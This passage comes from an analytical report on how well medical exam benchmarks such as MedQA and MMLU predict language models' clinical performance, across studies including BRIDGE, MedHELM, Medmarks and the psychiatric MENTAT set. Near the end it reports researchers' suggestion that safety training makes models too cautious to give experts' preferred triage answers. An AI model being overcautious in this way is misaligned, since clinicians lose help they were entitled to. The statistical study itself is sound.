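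A press release, Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*, contrasts that 44.8 with a score of 92 on medical exams and attributes both to the same model. In fact the 92 belongs to DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, and comes from another team's study. DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.2 on BRIDGE, so the mistake hardly changes the gap. The reading in Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) is more misleading. The article takes 44.8 to mean that the best model handled fewer than half of the clinical tasks, but the figure is an average of very different measures:

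| Type of task | Measure | Best score without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one statement follows from another | Accuracy | 87.6 |
| Sorting texts into categories, such as a diagnosis | Accuracy | 70.9 |
| Marking each symptom, disease or drug in a note | F1 | 49.4 |
| Judging how similar two texts are | Accuracy | 48.5 |
| Summarising | ROUGE | 34.7 |
| Extracting events with details such as their timing | F1 | 31.8 |
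| Answering health questions | ROUGE | 18.4 |
| Assigning standard medical codes | Accuracy or F1 | 9.9 |

F1 falls when a model misses items or adds wrong ones. ROUGE counts the words and phrases that the model's text shares with a reference text. If the reference reply is "Go to the emergency department tonight" and the model writes "You need urgent hospital care now", the model scores zero because the two share no words, although a clinician might accept either. A low ROUGE score may reflect different wording rather than bad medicine. Wu and colleagues also give no score for clinicians on the same tasks, so we don't know how far 44.8 is below a doctor's score.

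Some of the gap comes from models not knowing what kind of output a task requires. When Wu and colleagues put five solved examples in the prompt, 91 of the 95 models improved, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest score in the study. Scores without examples have barely moved since. *BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)* (2025), the public leaderboard from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, covered 107 models in April 2026, and Google's open model Gemma 4 31B led with 46.7. However, the proprietary models its makers name are Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and older ones, so its top score is weak evidence about the frontier models of late 2026.

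The answer format can't fully explain the drop, because a similar one appears in a test where models still choose between options. *MLB* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on Chinese clinical material from 64 specialties. The best model overall, Kimi-K2-Instruct, scored 87.8% on understanding medical records but 61.3% on patient-facing tasks, such as explaining a report or advising which department to visit. The patient-facing questions are all multiple-choice. They may simply be hard, since He and colleagues had language models write wrong options that would appeal to people with common misconceptions.

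A test that looks like clinical work needs checking as much as an exam does. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski quotes researchers who found that how often a health chatbot underestimated urgency depended heavily on the test's format. Kucharski also recalls the announcement that OpenEvidence, a product that answers clinicians' questions, had scored 100% on the USMLE, and wonders how people would have reacted to a low score. They might have dismissed the exam as unrealistic or treated the result as a weakness to fix.

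### A gap in level and a change in order

Even a perfectly fair comparison of levels would leave open whether exams rank models correctly. Here are three invented models, with two possible sets of results on a ward task:

| Model | Exam (%) | Ward task, first possibility (%) | Ward task, second possibility (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Q | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| R | 90 | 50 | 40 |

In both cases, the models score an average of 40 points lower on the ward than on exams. In the first, the correlation between the two scores is 1, so a hospital that picked the model with the best exam score would also get the best one for the ward. In the second, the correlation is −0.5, and the model with the worst exam score does best on the ward. If a study reports only the averages, 80% on exams and 40% on the ward, readers can't tell which case applies.

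A gap of this size counts most against the claim that a high exam score makes a model good enough to use. But someone who has measured how the two scores are related could still predict the clinical score from the exam score. In the first possibility, subtracting 40 from the exam score always gives the clinical score. The gap also doesn't show whether the model that does better in the exam does better on clinical tasks.

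Researchers need both exam and clinical scores for each model to test whether the two rank models in the same order. The main text of the BRIDGE paper gives no correlation with exam scores. The medical model Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical scored 20.2 on BRIDGE, while the general model it is based on scored 29.0. Wu and colleagues suspect that some medical models were trained too heavily on sets of medical questions. If that training also raised their exam scores, an exam would rank such pairs in the wrong order, but the main text doesn't report those scores.

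MedHELM offers better evidence on how models rank. In *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026) worked with 29 clinicians to sort 121 medical tasks into five categories, then tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025 on 37 benchmarks covering those categories. Fourteen of the datasets are private, so the models are less likely to have been trained on the answers. Three language models marked the open-ended answers. Their agreement with clinicians' ratings was 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians themselves.

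Bedi and colleagues compare their ranking with general leaderboards instead of correlating it with exam scores. But MedQA is one of the 37 benchmarks, and they publish every model's score on it, so anyone can calculate the correlation:

| Category | Example | Range of scores | Rank correlation with MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | writing care instructions | 0.76–0.89 | 0.75 |
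| Clinical note generation | writing a discharge summary | 0.74–0.85 | 0.76 |
| Medical research assistance | screening patients for a trial | 0.65–0.75 | 0.78 |
| Clinical decision support | planning treatment | 0.63–0.77 | 0.54 (without the four exam benchmarks) |
| Administration and workflow | processing referrals | 0.53–0.63 | 0.52 |

A model's average score across the four categories other than decision support has a rank correlation of 0.77 with its MedQA score and a linear correlation of 0.76, though the linear figure has a wide 95% interval of 0.20 to 0.95. So MedQA scores predicted fairly well how these models ranked at writing notes and advising patients, the kind of open-ended work that critics say the exam misses.

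The correlation for decision support is weaker because of one model. GPT-4o mini came last on MedQA but third on the decision-support tasks, mainly because it scored 0.91 at predicting events such as readmission from patients' records, where no other model scored above 0.64. Without GPT-4o mini, the correlation would be 0.90 instead of 0.54. This doesn't justify excluding the model, but a correlation that depends so heavily on one model is not a firm basis for choosing a system to help with treatment.

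MedHELM also shows how much the gap between exam and clinical scores depends on how the clinical work is marked. The nine models scored 0.75 to 0.92 on MedQA, not much higher than their scores for writing notes. On BRIDGE's task of summarising a hospital stay, GPT-4o scored 18.6 out of 100 by ROUGE. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored the equivalent of 64 on MedHELM's similar task of writing discharge documents, where language models judged accuracy, completeness and clarity.

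Bedi and colleagues themselves are more pessimistic and argue that general benchmarks cannot reliably predict medical performance. They report that Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from the 86th percentile on general leaderboards to the 44th on MedHELM, and GPT-4o from the 80th to the 56th. These drops are weaker evidence than they look, because the general percentiles probably come from longer lists of models. The 44th and 56th percentiles match sixth and fifth place out of nine, but no place out of nine gives 80 or 86. A model that beats most of a long list will usually fall in percentile when the list shrinks to nine strong competitors, even if no two models change places.

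In more recent results, the gap between exam and practice scores is smaller, and the systems rank in much the same order on both. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports a *Nature Medicine* study of three general models and two clinical retrieval tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate, which look up medical sources and have a language model answer from them. Gemini led on licensing exam questions with 97.4%, and GPT led on open-ended medical conversations with 88.0%, well above the range that Gong and colleagues found for tests of practice. All three general models beat both retrieval tools on both tests. At least eight of the ten pairs of systems ranked the same way on the exam and in the conversations, but a buyer choosing by exam score would have picked Gemini over GPT, which did best in the conversations.

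The linear correlation between MedQA scores and performance on clinical tasks is −0.06 in Alaa and colleagues' results and 0.76 in MedHELM's. These results seem to contradict each other, but the samples are so small that a true correlation of 0.4 would be compatible with both.

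## How strong the correlation is across published clinical studies

In *Questioning Our Questions*, Kim and Yoon (2025) combined 702 results from 168 published studies, covering 85 language models and 195 clinical tasks. The average rank correlation with clinical results was 0.59 for MedQA scores and 0.52 for MMLU scores. Both figures depend heavily on how the researchers calculated them and on what they counted as clinical.

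### From 19,322 papers to one number

The researchers searched for papers from January 2023 to early January 2025 that combined a term for language models, a medical term and a term for evaluation, such as "GPT-4", "breast cancer" and "accuracy". They used Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, to screen abstracts and full texts before people reviewed them, narrowing 19,322 papers to 168. Every study had to test at least three language models because calculating a correlation requires a ranking.

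They took one score per model and task from each study, preferring the simplest prompt and the most common measure. A study that covered several medical fields or skills counted as several tasks. They dropped results based on fewer than 20 cases, converted every score to a scale from 0 to 100, and reversed measures where lower is better.

The study took its benchmark scores from papers and developers' reports rather than from new tests of the models. Many scores were missing: 42.4% for the medical benchmarks and 40.6% for the others. The study filled the gaps with multiple imputation, which predicts a model's missing score from its scores on other benchmarks. In a test that hid a tenth of the known scores, the predictions were off by an average of 2.0 points for medical benchmarks and 4.2 for the others.

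Finally, they ranked the models within each task, once by benchmark score and once by clinical result, and calculated a correlation. They averaged these correlations over all tasks, weighting each by the logarithm of its number of cases. Suppose three tasks have 1,000, 100 and 20 cases and rank correlations of 0.5, 1 and −0.5. The weights are 6.9, 4.6 and 3.0, so the average is

(6.9 × 0.5 + 4.6 × 1 − 3.0 × 0.5) / (6.9 + 4.6 + 3.0) = 0.45

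The logarithm keeps a few large studies from dominating. A task with 50 times as many cases counts only 2.3 times as much.

### The results for each benchmark

Kim and Yoon published the correlations both with the filled-in scores and without them:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Rank correlation with clinical results | Without filled-in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | medical licensing questions | 0.588 | 0.603 |
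| MMLU medical genetics | one MMLU subject | 0.562 | 0.607 |
| MMLU college medicine | one MMLU subject | 0.550 | 0.587 |
| MMLU professional medicine | one MMLU subject | 0.545 | 0.557 |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | one MMLU subject | 0.542 | 0.607 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 0.540 | 0.567 |
| MedMCQA | medical entrance exams | 0.539 | 0.597 |
| HumanEval | short programming tasks | 0.524 | 0.522 |
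| MMLU | all 57 subjects | 0.518 | 0.515 |
| BBH | hard reasoning puzzles | 0.446 | 0.551 |
| MMLU college biology | one MMLU subject | 0.446 | 0.453 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 0.423 | 0.258 |
| MMLU-Pro | harder version of MMLU | 0.404 | 0.166 |
| PubMedQA | questions on research abstracts | 0.390 | 0.382 |
| MMLU anatomy | one MMLU subject | 0.297 | 0.543 |

The correlation for MMLU as a whole is about 0.52 with or without the filled-in scores, so they don't affect the main answer to a buyer's question. They matter a great deal lower in the table. Anatomy ranks last with them but above MMLU as a whole without them. Kim and Yoon describe anatomy as consistently weak, but their second set of figures contradicts this. The correlation for MMLU-Pro falls from 0.40 to 0.17, but only 65 models had a published MMLU-Pro score, compared with 116 for MMLU, so neither figure is good evidence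 that the harder test is a worse guide.

Benchmarks correlate much more strongly with one another. MedQA's rank correlation averages 0.81 with the other medical benchmarks and 0.87 with the non-medical ones. Kim and Yoon treat the drop from those figures to 0.59 as steep, but part of it arises because each task had so few models. The 195 tasks had 3.6 models each on average, and with three models rho can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Averaging such coarse values tends to understate the correlation. If two sets of normally distributed scores would have a rank correlation of 0.70 across many models, tasks with three or four models would give an average of only 0.56 to 0.59.

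Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, doesn't have this bias. It is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau between MedQA and clinical results was 0.52, so if there are no ties, they put about 76% of pairs in the same order. For MMLU and clinical results it was 0.44, or 72% of pairs. Between MedQA and the other medical benchmarks it averaged 0.66, or 83% of pairs, about seven percentage points more than between MedQA and clinical results.

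Noise in the clinical results also lowers the correlations. If two models have true accuracies of 60% and 66%, the weaker one will score higher in roughly a quarter of tests with 50 cases. In many papers, the researchers also didn't report which version of ChatGPT or another commercial model they had used, so Kim and Yoon assumed it was the newest one available some months before submission or publication. Wrong guesses would usually weaken the correlation.

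### What counted as clinical

A more serious problem is that much of the "real-world clinical performance" in the pooled studies was measured with exam questions, as in MMLU. Of the 702 results, 463 (66%) came from multiple-choice questions, and experts rated the model's answers in the other 239. Board exams and quizzes supplied 39% of the results, and clinical vignettes supplied another 39%. The vignettes were case descriptions based on real patient data, published case reports or patients that a language model had invented.

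A correlation between MedQA and a board exam in surgery says little about surgery. Kim and Yoon split the MedQA correlation by source, and it falls as the material becomes less like an exam:

| Source of the questions | Rank correlation with MedQA | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Board exams | 0.76 | 19 |
| Quizzes | 0.66 | 20 |
| Patients' frequently asked questions | 0.58 | 8 |
| Clinical vignettes | 0.54 | 34 |
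| Other | 0.36 | 13 |

How the answers were marked mattered less. The correlation was 0.60 for multiple-choice tasks and 0.55 for tasks where experts rated the answers. With 69 tasks in one group and 25 in the other, chance could easily produce that difference. If exam technique were the main reason exam scores predict clinical scores, the correlation should have fallen much further on tasks without answer options. For a hospital, the correlations of 0.54 for vignettes and 0.55 for expert ratings are more relevant than the headline 0.59. MedQA scores still ranked nearly three in four pairs correctly.

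Kim and Yoon give these breakdowns only for MedQA. MMLU probably follows a similar pattern, because the two tests had a rank correlation of 0.91 across the 77 models with scores on both.

### Why school mathematics did as well as medicine

GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems, and HumanEval of short programming tasks. Neither contains medicine, yet both predicted clinical results about as well as MMLU's professional medicine questions did. Across the whole table, the average correlation with clinical results is 0.50 for the nine medical benchmarks and 0.48 for the six others.

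The simplest explanation is that GSM8K and HumanEval rank models in nearly the same order as MedQA. As with the Swedish exam, if a benchmark predicts clinical results only through what it shares with MedQA, its correlation with those results should equal its correlation with MedQA times 0.588. The first column of figures below comes from Kim and Yoon, and the expected values are calculated from that rule.

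| Benchmark | Rank correlation with MedQA | Models | Expected clinical correlation | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.91 | 77 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| GSM8K | 0.91 | 51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| BBH | 0.90 | 37 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| HumanEval | 0.88 | 41 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.85 | 47 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| MATH | 0.84 | 35 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

The rule is only approximate because the correlations come from different sets of models, but it fits MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval to within 0.02, and none of the six benchmarks does noticeably better than expected. Mathematics and programming scores seem to account for most of MedQA's predictive value and to add nothing beyond it, while medical questions add a little. Based on Kendall's tau, MedQA ranks about three more pairs of models in a hundred correctly than GSM8K does.

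We would expect this if a general factor underlay benchmark scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, all ten benchmarks had loadings above 0.76 on a single factor, meaning that each correlated at least that closely with general ability. Kim and Yoon found a rank correlation of 0.87 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro across 41 models. Krakauer reports a correlation of only 0.04 between the same two tests and takes it as a sign that programming and difficult general knowledge are almost independent. That would be an important exception, but it may rest on as few as five models, the minimum Krakauer required for a pair of benchmarks.

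Another explanation, less favorable to MMLU, is that the published studies mostly compared models of clearly different ability. GPT models account for 51.7% of the results, and many papers of the time compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, which does better on almost any sensible test. Both explanations are probably partly right, and the pooled data can't separate them. If the second accounts for most of the correlation, MMLU would be less useful to a hospital choosing between two models of similar strength than the figure of 0.52 suggests.

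### Differences between tasks and fields

An average over all clinical work conceals large differences between kinds of work. This is how closely MedQA's ranking matched the clinical one for each type of task:

| Type of task | Rank correlation with MedQA | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending treatment | 0.80 | 5 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 | 25 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 | 26 |
| Answering patients | 0.52 | 7 |
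| Overall management | 0.48 | 14 |
| Extracting information from text | 0.28 | 13 |

Overall management means looking after a patient over time, beyond a single diagnosis or treatment. Triage has no row of its own.

With three or four models per task, a single task's rho has a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 or more. An average over five tasks therefore has a margin of error of at least ±0.4, so the true value for treatment could easily be 0.5 rather than 0.80. There is stronger evidence of a difference between larger groups of tasks. The average rho is 0.70 across the 51 diagnosis and clinical knowledge tasks, and about 0.38 across the 27 management and information extraction tasks. A gap that wide would be unusual if MedQA predicted performance equally well on all four types of task.

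The evidence is mixed on whether MedQA scores reflect how well models communicate. Kim and Yoon conclude that they don't, but their correlation of 0.52 is based on seven tasks. In MedHELM's results, the rank correlation between MedQA and patient communication was 0.75, though with only nine models.

The differences between medical fields are almost as wide:

| Field | Rank correlation with MedQA | Tasks |
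|---|---|---|
| Orthopaedics and procedures | 0.87 | 9 |
| Paediatrics and genetic disorders | 0.82 | 4 |
| Neurology and psychiatry | 0.72 | 6 |
| Dermatology and imaging | 0.62 | 10 |
| Other | 0.59 | 11 |
| Emergency and critical care | 0.48 | 8 |
| Oncology | 0.45 | 8 |
| General internal medicine | 0.38 | 22 |

The correlations for psychiatry (0.72, from six tasks) and oncology (0.45, from eight) have margins of error that overlap almost completely, so the difference is not a reason for encouragement in psychiatry or alarm in oncology. The gap between orthopaedics and general internal medicine is about two and a half times its standard error. That would be persuasive if someone had chosen those two fields in advance, but it is weaker evidence here because it is the widest of the 28 gaps among eight fields. Cardiology has no separate figure.

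Researchers may also have used different kinds of tasks to test different fields. If orthopaedic studies relied more on board questions and internal medicine studies more on patient records, the table would show a difference between fields even if MedQA predicted performance equally well in every field on the same kind of task. Separating the effect of field from the effect of task type would take far more than 78 tasks.

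### The same models on every test

Pooling published studies creates a problem that weighting cannot fix, because each model has faced a different set of tasks. Kim and Yoon tried to allow for this with a statistical model that estimated each language model's general clinical ability after adjusting for task type, question source and marking method. GPT-4 and GPT-4o ranked highest, often above the average for doctors. Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that scored 6.36% on the Swedish doctors' exam, was the only open model to pass the threshold for human-level performance. The researchers warn that few comparisons link it to the other models. Their search also ended too early to include much on models that reason at length before answering.

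*Medmarks*, the newer suite from Warner and colleagues, avoids the first problem and reduces the second because it runs the same models on every test. Nineteen of its benchmarks have answers that a program can check. Most of these are multiple-choice, including MedQA, MedMCQA and the health questions from MMLU-Pro, but one requires medical calculations. The open-ended benchmarks include health conversations, consumers' questions about medicines, notes written from doctor-patient conversations, and treatment plans.

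The researchers compare models by win rate. On each benchmark, a model's win rate is the share of the other models that it beats, with a tie counting as half. They then average over benchmarks, giving larger ones slightly more weight. These are the twelve models that took both parts:

| Model | Win rate, checkable tasks | Win rate, open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.663 | 0.471 |
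| GPT-5.1 | 0.640 | 0.624 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.626 | 0.500 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.624 | 0.639 |
| GLM 4.7 | 0.620 | 0.452 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.603 | 0.516 |
| Baichuan M3 235B | 0.598 | 0.568 |
| gpt-oss 120b | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.559 | 0.413 |
| Baichuan M2 32B | 0.552 | 0.476 |
| gpt-oss 20b | 0.536 | 0.427 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.502 | 0.363 |

The two columns have a linear correlation of 0.63 and a rank correlation of 0.55, and 46 of the 66 possible pairs of models (70%) are in the same order in both. That is close to what Kim and Yoon found with older models and a quite different method. But the 95% interval for the linear correlation runs from 0.09 to 0.89, and removing just one model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, raises the rank correlation from 0.55 to 0.71.

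Model size accounts for much of the agreement. The twelve models range from one that fits on a single graphics card to some of the largest then available. Across all 61 models, the average win rate on the checkable tasks rises steadily from 0.37 for the smallest group to 0.65 for the commercial models. The four smallest of the twelve are also the four weakest on the checkable tasks, and three of them rank last on the open-ended tasks.

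Medical training can improve open-ended work without improving exam-style scores. Baichuan M3, a version of Qwen3 235B with further medical training, had a slightly lower win rate than the original on the checkable tasks (0.598 against 0.603) but a clearly higher one on the open-ended tasks (0.568 against 0.516).

Multiple-choice scores also differ for reasons unrelated to medicine. Grok 4's score on a set of 100 difficult questions varied by 11 percentage points when Warner and colleagues shuffled the answer options, but by only 2 when they repeated the test with the order unchanged. A doctor who reviewed a sample of MedQA questions found some that nobody could answer properly because they referred to a photograph or heart tracing that the dataset leaves out.

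The open-ended scores also have a weakness, because language models assigned them. *Medmarks* uses two judges for most benchmarks, and one of them is nearly always from OpenAI. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which the correlation between such judges and human experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Agreement tended to be weakest on open-ended counselling. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of answers, but a consistent preference for long replies or a familiar style does not. OpenAI's four models did well on the open-ended part, but leaving them out lowers the rank correlation to 0.33, so a bias in their favour doesn't explain why the two parts rank models differently.

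### Where the correlation disappears

Other recent comparisons also range from fairly strong agreement to none. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) tests several ways of combining results on MedQA, MedMCQA and a harder medical exam into one model ranking, and compares each ranking with outside evaluations. The figures below are for the paper's proposed method, and the last column assumes no ties.

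| Outside evaluation | Models | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedHELM's mixed medical tasks | 6 | 0.73 | 87% |
| People's votes on medical answers | 36 | 0.59 | 80% |
| Open-ended clinical questions | 12 | 0.49 | 74% |
| Summaries of clinical notes | 14 | −0.28 | 36% |

The correlation with people's votes is the most precise because it covers by far the most models, but voters may reward a clear and confident answer more than a correct one. The MedHELM correlation is inflated because MedHELM includes MedQA. The negative correlation for summaries could be due to chance, but it provides no evidence that exam scores help in choosing a model to summarise notes.

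*FDARxBench* (2026) reports an even lower correlation. Ten models answered questions about generic drugs that required them to combine several passages of a supplied text, and their scores had a linear correlation of −0.41 with their MedQA scores. The paper calls this "particularly telling" and suggests that MedQA rewards memorised knowledge while the new questions reward inference. But it also warns about its sample size, and with ten models the 95% interval runs from −0.83 to 0.30, so the data don't show that models with better exam scores are worse at reading.

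*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (November 2026) reported results for ten models on 1,536 items that doctors had written from Chinese-language material. The models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 on knowledge of guidelines and between 0.182 and 0.447 on scenarios built from real laboratory work, and they ranked differently on the two. The guideline scores span only about two percentage points, so even small errors can change that ranking.

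Correlations are weakest on tasks that give the model a text containing the facts, such as extracting information (0.28 in Kim and Yoon's data), summarising notes and combining passages about drugs. Because the facts are in the text, remembering medicine helps less than it does in diagnosis. MedHELM is the main exception, with a rank correlation of 0.76 between MedQA and writing clinical notes, but its nine models are too few to settle the matter. A department has some reason to consider exam scores when shortlisting models for diagnosis, but much less when it wants a model to extract drug doses from old letters.

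## Whether the relation holds within one specialty

Kim and Yoon's pooled correlations for single fields come from few tasks, each tested on few models. Better evidence requires testing many models on the same specialist tasks. Two research teams have tried this in psychiatry, a demanding case because psychiatrists judge the severity of an illness mostly from what patients say and do, and seldom from a blood test or a scan.

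### MENTAT's questions

*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) introduced MENTAT, a set of 203 questions that American psychiatrists wrote without help from language models. One psychiatrist wrote each question, another checked it, and they settled disagreements by debate. Each question has five options, so guessing scores 20%.

| Task | Questions | What a question asks | Answer |
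|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 50 | the most likely disorder | one right option |
| Treatment | 47 | which drug or dose to start or change | one right option |
| Monitoring | 49 | what to check after starting a drug, or whether to change it | one right option |
| Triage | 28 | what level of care someone needs, or what to do next | disputable |
| Documentation | 29 | which billing code or summary fits a long report | disputable |

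The questions are in exam format, but they are more practical than those in most exams. In one, a woman with depression has partly improved on escitalopram, her psychiatrist decides to add aripiprazole, and the model must choose the starting dose.

MENTAT's triage category covers more than urgency. Some questions are about urgent cases, such as what to do with a man police found on a car park roof who is now raising his fists at the interviewer. Another is about how a psychiatrist should respond when a patient waves from across the gym. A model's triage score therefore also reflects its professional judgement in situations where nobody is in danger.

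### How expert ratings became answers

For triage and documentation, the team wanted questions on which competent psychiatrists disagree, such as whether to admit someone against their will. Eight psychiatrists rated the validity of every option from 0 to 100, producing 657 sets of ratings for the 57 questions.

A plain average would mix up people who rate generously with people who rate strictly. The team therefore used only the order of the ratings. If a psychiatrist gave option A 80 and option B 60, A beat B, and equal ratings counted as no comparison. A Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of ranking competitors from their wins and losses, then gave each option a strength β such that

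P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(β_B − β_A))

Suppose the five options have strengths (β) of 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. The first option would beat the second in 62% of comparisons. Lamparth and colleagues calculated each option's share of the overall preference by dividing its e^β by the sum of e^β over all five, which here gives about 43%, 26%, 16%, 10% and 6%. They also estimated two numbers for each psychiatrist to allow for differences in how sharply people separate the options.

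The option with the largest share counts as the right answer. The question writer's own answer was always among the experts' top three, but not always first. In the example, a model that picked the 26% option would score zero, just like one that picked the 6% option. Accuracy therefore doesn't reflect how far experts disagree, although the labels record it. Lamparth and colleagues used accuracy because a finer measure would need probabilities that most commercial models don't provide.

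### Results by task

The team set aside 20 questions as examples and tested 22 models on the other 183. They left out one model that did no better than guessing. These are the average scores of the other 21 models, and of the eight among them that came from OpenAI and Anthropic:

| Task | All models | OpenAI and Anthropic models |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Treatment | 0.74 | 0.92 |
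| Monitoring | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Triage | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Documentation | 0.44 | 0.46 |

The commercial models, which are generally the strongest, do much better than the others on the first three tasks but are level with them on the last two. A department could reasonably conclude that general ability helps with psychiatric knowledge but not with judgement. *PsychiatryBench* (Fouda, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' answers had substantial gaps in consistency and safety, especially on management and multi-turn follow-up.

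MENTAT also allows a direct comparison with MMLU, but for only seven of the 21 models. Their MMLU scores are listed in OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public table of benchmark results. The rank correlations in the last row are calculated from the two sets of published scores, and neither source reports them.

| Model | MMLU (%) | Diagnosis (%) | Treatment (%) | Monitoring (%) | Triage (%) | Documentation (%) |
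|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 91.8 | 96 | 95 | 98 | 46 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 88.7 | 93 | 98 | 86 | 42 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.3 | 85 | 95 | 83 | 54 | 48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8 | 85 | 88 | 76 | 50 | 48 |
| o1-mini | 85.2 | 89 | 86 | 86 | 50 | 44 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.0 | 91 | 95 | 71 | 42 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 78 | 83 | 60 | 50 | 37 |
| Rank correlation with MMLU | | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 | −0.15 | 0.58 |

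MMLU scores predict how these models rank fairly well on diagnosis, treatment and monitoring, but not on triage. Seven models are too few to say much more. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.98 for monitoring and from about −0.8 to 0.7 for triage. The results also depend on Llama 3.1 8B, which scores far lower than the others on MMLU. Without it, the correlation for diagnosis falls from 0.67 to 0.46, and the one for triage rises to zero.

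MMLU also doesn't measure whether a model's accuracy changes with details that should not affect the answer. Lamparth and colleagues varied such details and found that, on triage questions, the models' average accuracy was 0.59 when the patient was a man, 0.51 when the patient was a woman and 0.34 when the patient was non-binary. They found no consistent pattern across tasks and models, so a department would have to test the specific model it is considering.

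Four of the models also wrote one-sentence answers to some questions without seeing the options. Their answers often differed a lot from the experts', even on treatment, where GPT-4o had picked the right option 98% of the time. Lamparth and colleagues take this as a reason to test free-text answers as well, but their measure compares wording and can be badly wrong. For example, GPT-4o got the worst possible consistency score when it replied in a full sentence that buspirone would be most appropriate and the expected answer was "Buspirone".

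### Whether the triage result is real

The finding that stronger models have no advantage on triage depends on seven open models: three from Google's Gemma 3 family, two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and two medical models. Lamparth and colleagues report that recent open models match or beat the commercial ones on triage and documentation. But these seven may have been tested on a slightly different set of questions, because their published triage percentages fit a total of 25 questions, while those of the other 14 models fit 26.

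Six of the seven models also appear in a separate table for a test in which the models first saw three solved examples, and all 30 of their task scores are identical to those in the main table. Two different prompts are very unlikely to produce identical scores, so the paper probably prints one set of results twice. If those results come from the test with examples, the seven models had an advantage, since examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's triage score from 50% to 64%.

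The results differ when the three groups are separated. The figures below are plain averages of the published scores, so they differ slightly from the paper's averages, which give more weight to precise scores.

| Task | Six other open models (%) | Eight OpenAI and Anthropic models (%) | Seven models in doubt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 66 | 89 | 74 |
| Treatment | 57 | 93 | 75 |
| Monitoring | 48 | 78 | 59 |
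| Triage | 40 | 48 | 65 |
| Documentation | 33 | 45 | 54 |

Among the 14 models that seem to have answered the same questions, the commercial ones lead on all five tasks, but by much less on triage and documentation. Across all 14, a model's average score on diagnosis, treatment and monitoring has a linear correlation of about 0.7 with its triage score and 0.9 with its documentation score. Among the eight commercial models alone, the correlations are about −0.3 and 0.3. General ability seems to matter for both tasks, at least when the comparison includes very weak models such as Llama 2.

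The triage test is too short to separate the good models, so that drop doesn't prove that the relation disappears among them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best triage score of the eight (54%) and GPT-4o had one of the two worst (42%), but that is a difference of only three right answers, 14 against 11.

Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models, puts a number on this problem:

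reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

A model with a true accuracy of about 50% will typically land 10 percentage points above or below it on a test of 25 questions, because the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) = 0.10. Suppose that the models' true triage abilities have a standard deviation of 8 points. Then

reliability = 0.08² / (0.08² + 0.10²) = 0.39

Because random error can't correlate with anything, the highest correlation that one could expect with another test, even one that measured the same ability without any error, is the square root of the reliability, or 0.62. If MMLU truly correlated with triage ability at 0.8, a study using these 25 questions would be expected to find about 0.5. The ceiling rises quickly with more questions:

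| Questions | Standard error | Reliability | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The 8 points are an assumption, and the calculated ceiling of 0.62 is somewhat too low for MENTAT. The calculation treats each model's chance error as independent, but the 14 models answered the same questions and tended to fail on the same ones, so an unusually hard set of questions would have lowered all their scores. This may be why the correlation across the 14 models, about 0.7, is slightly above the ceiling. Even so, a correlation near zero among a few good models on so short a test is weak evidence against MMLU as a predictor.

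The answer key adds to the uncertainty. In one triage question, a patient's mother asks about treatment, and the question writer's answer is to have her call the office for an update after the patient has left. Claude 3.5 Haiku's free-text answer was to tell her that the psychiatrist couldn't share details without the patient's consent. Lamparth and colleagues list this reply as incorrect, but many clinicians would probably defend it. The researchers suggest that models often fail on triage because safety training has made them too cautious to choose the experts' preferred answer. If so, a low triage score partly reflects a developer's policy, and a knowledge test would not be expected to predict it.

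### A longer test of psychiatric triage

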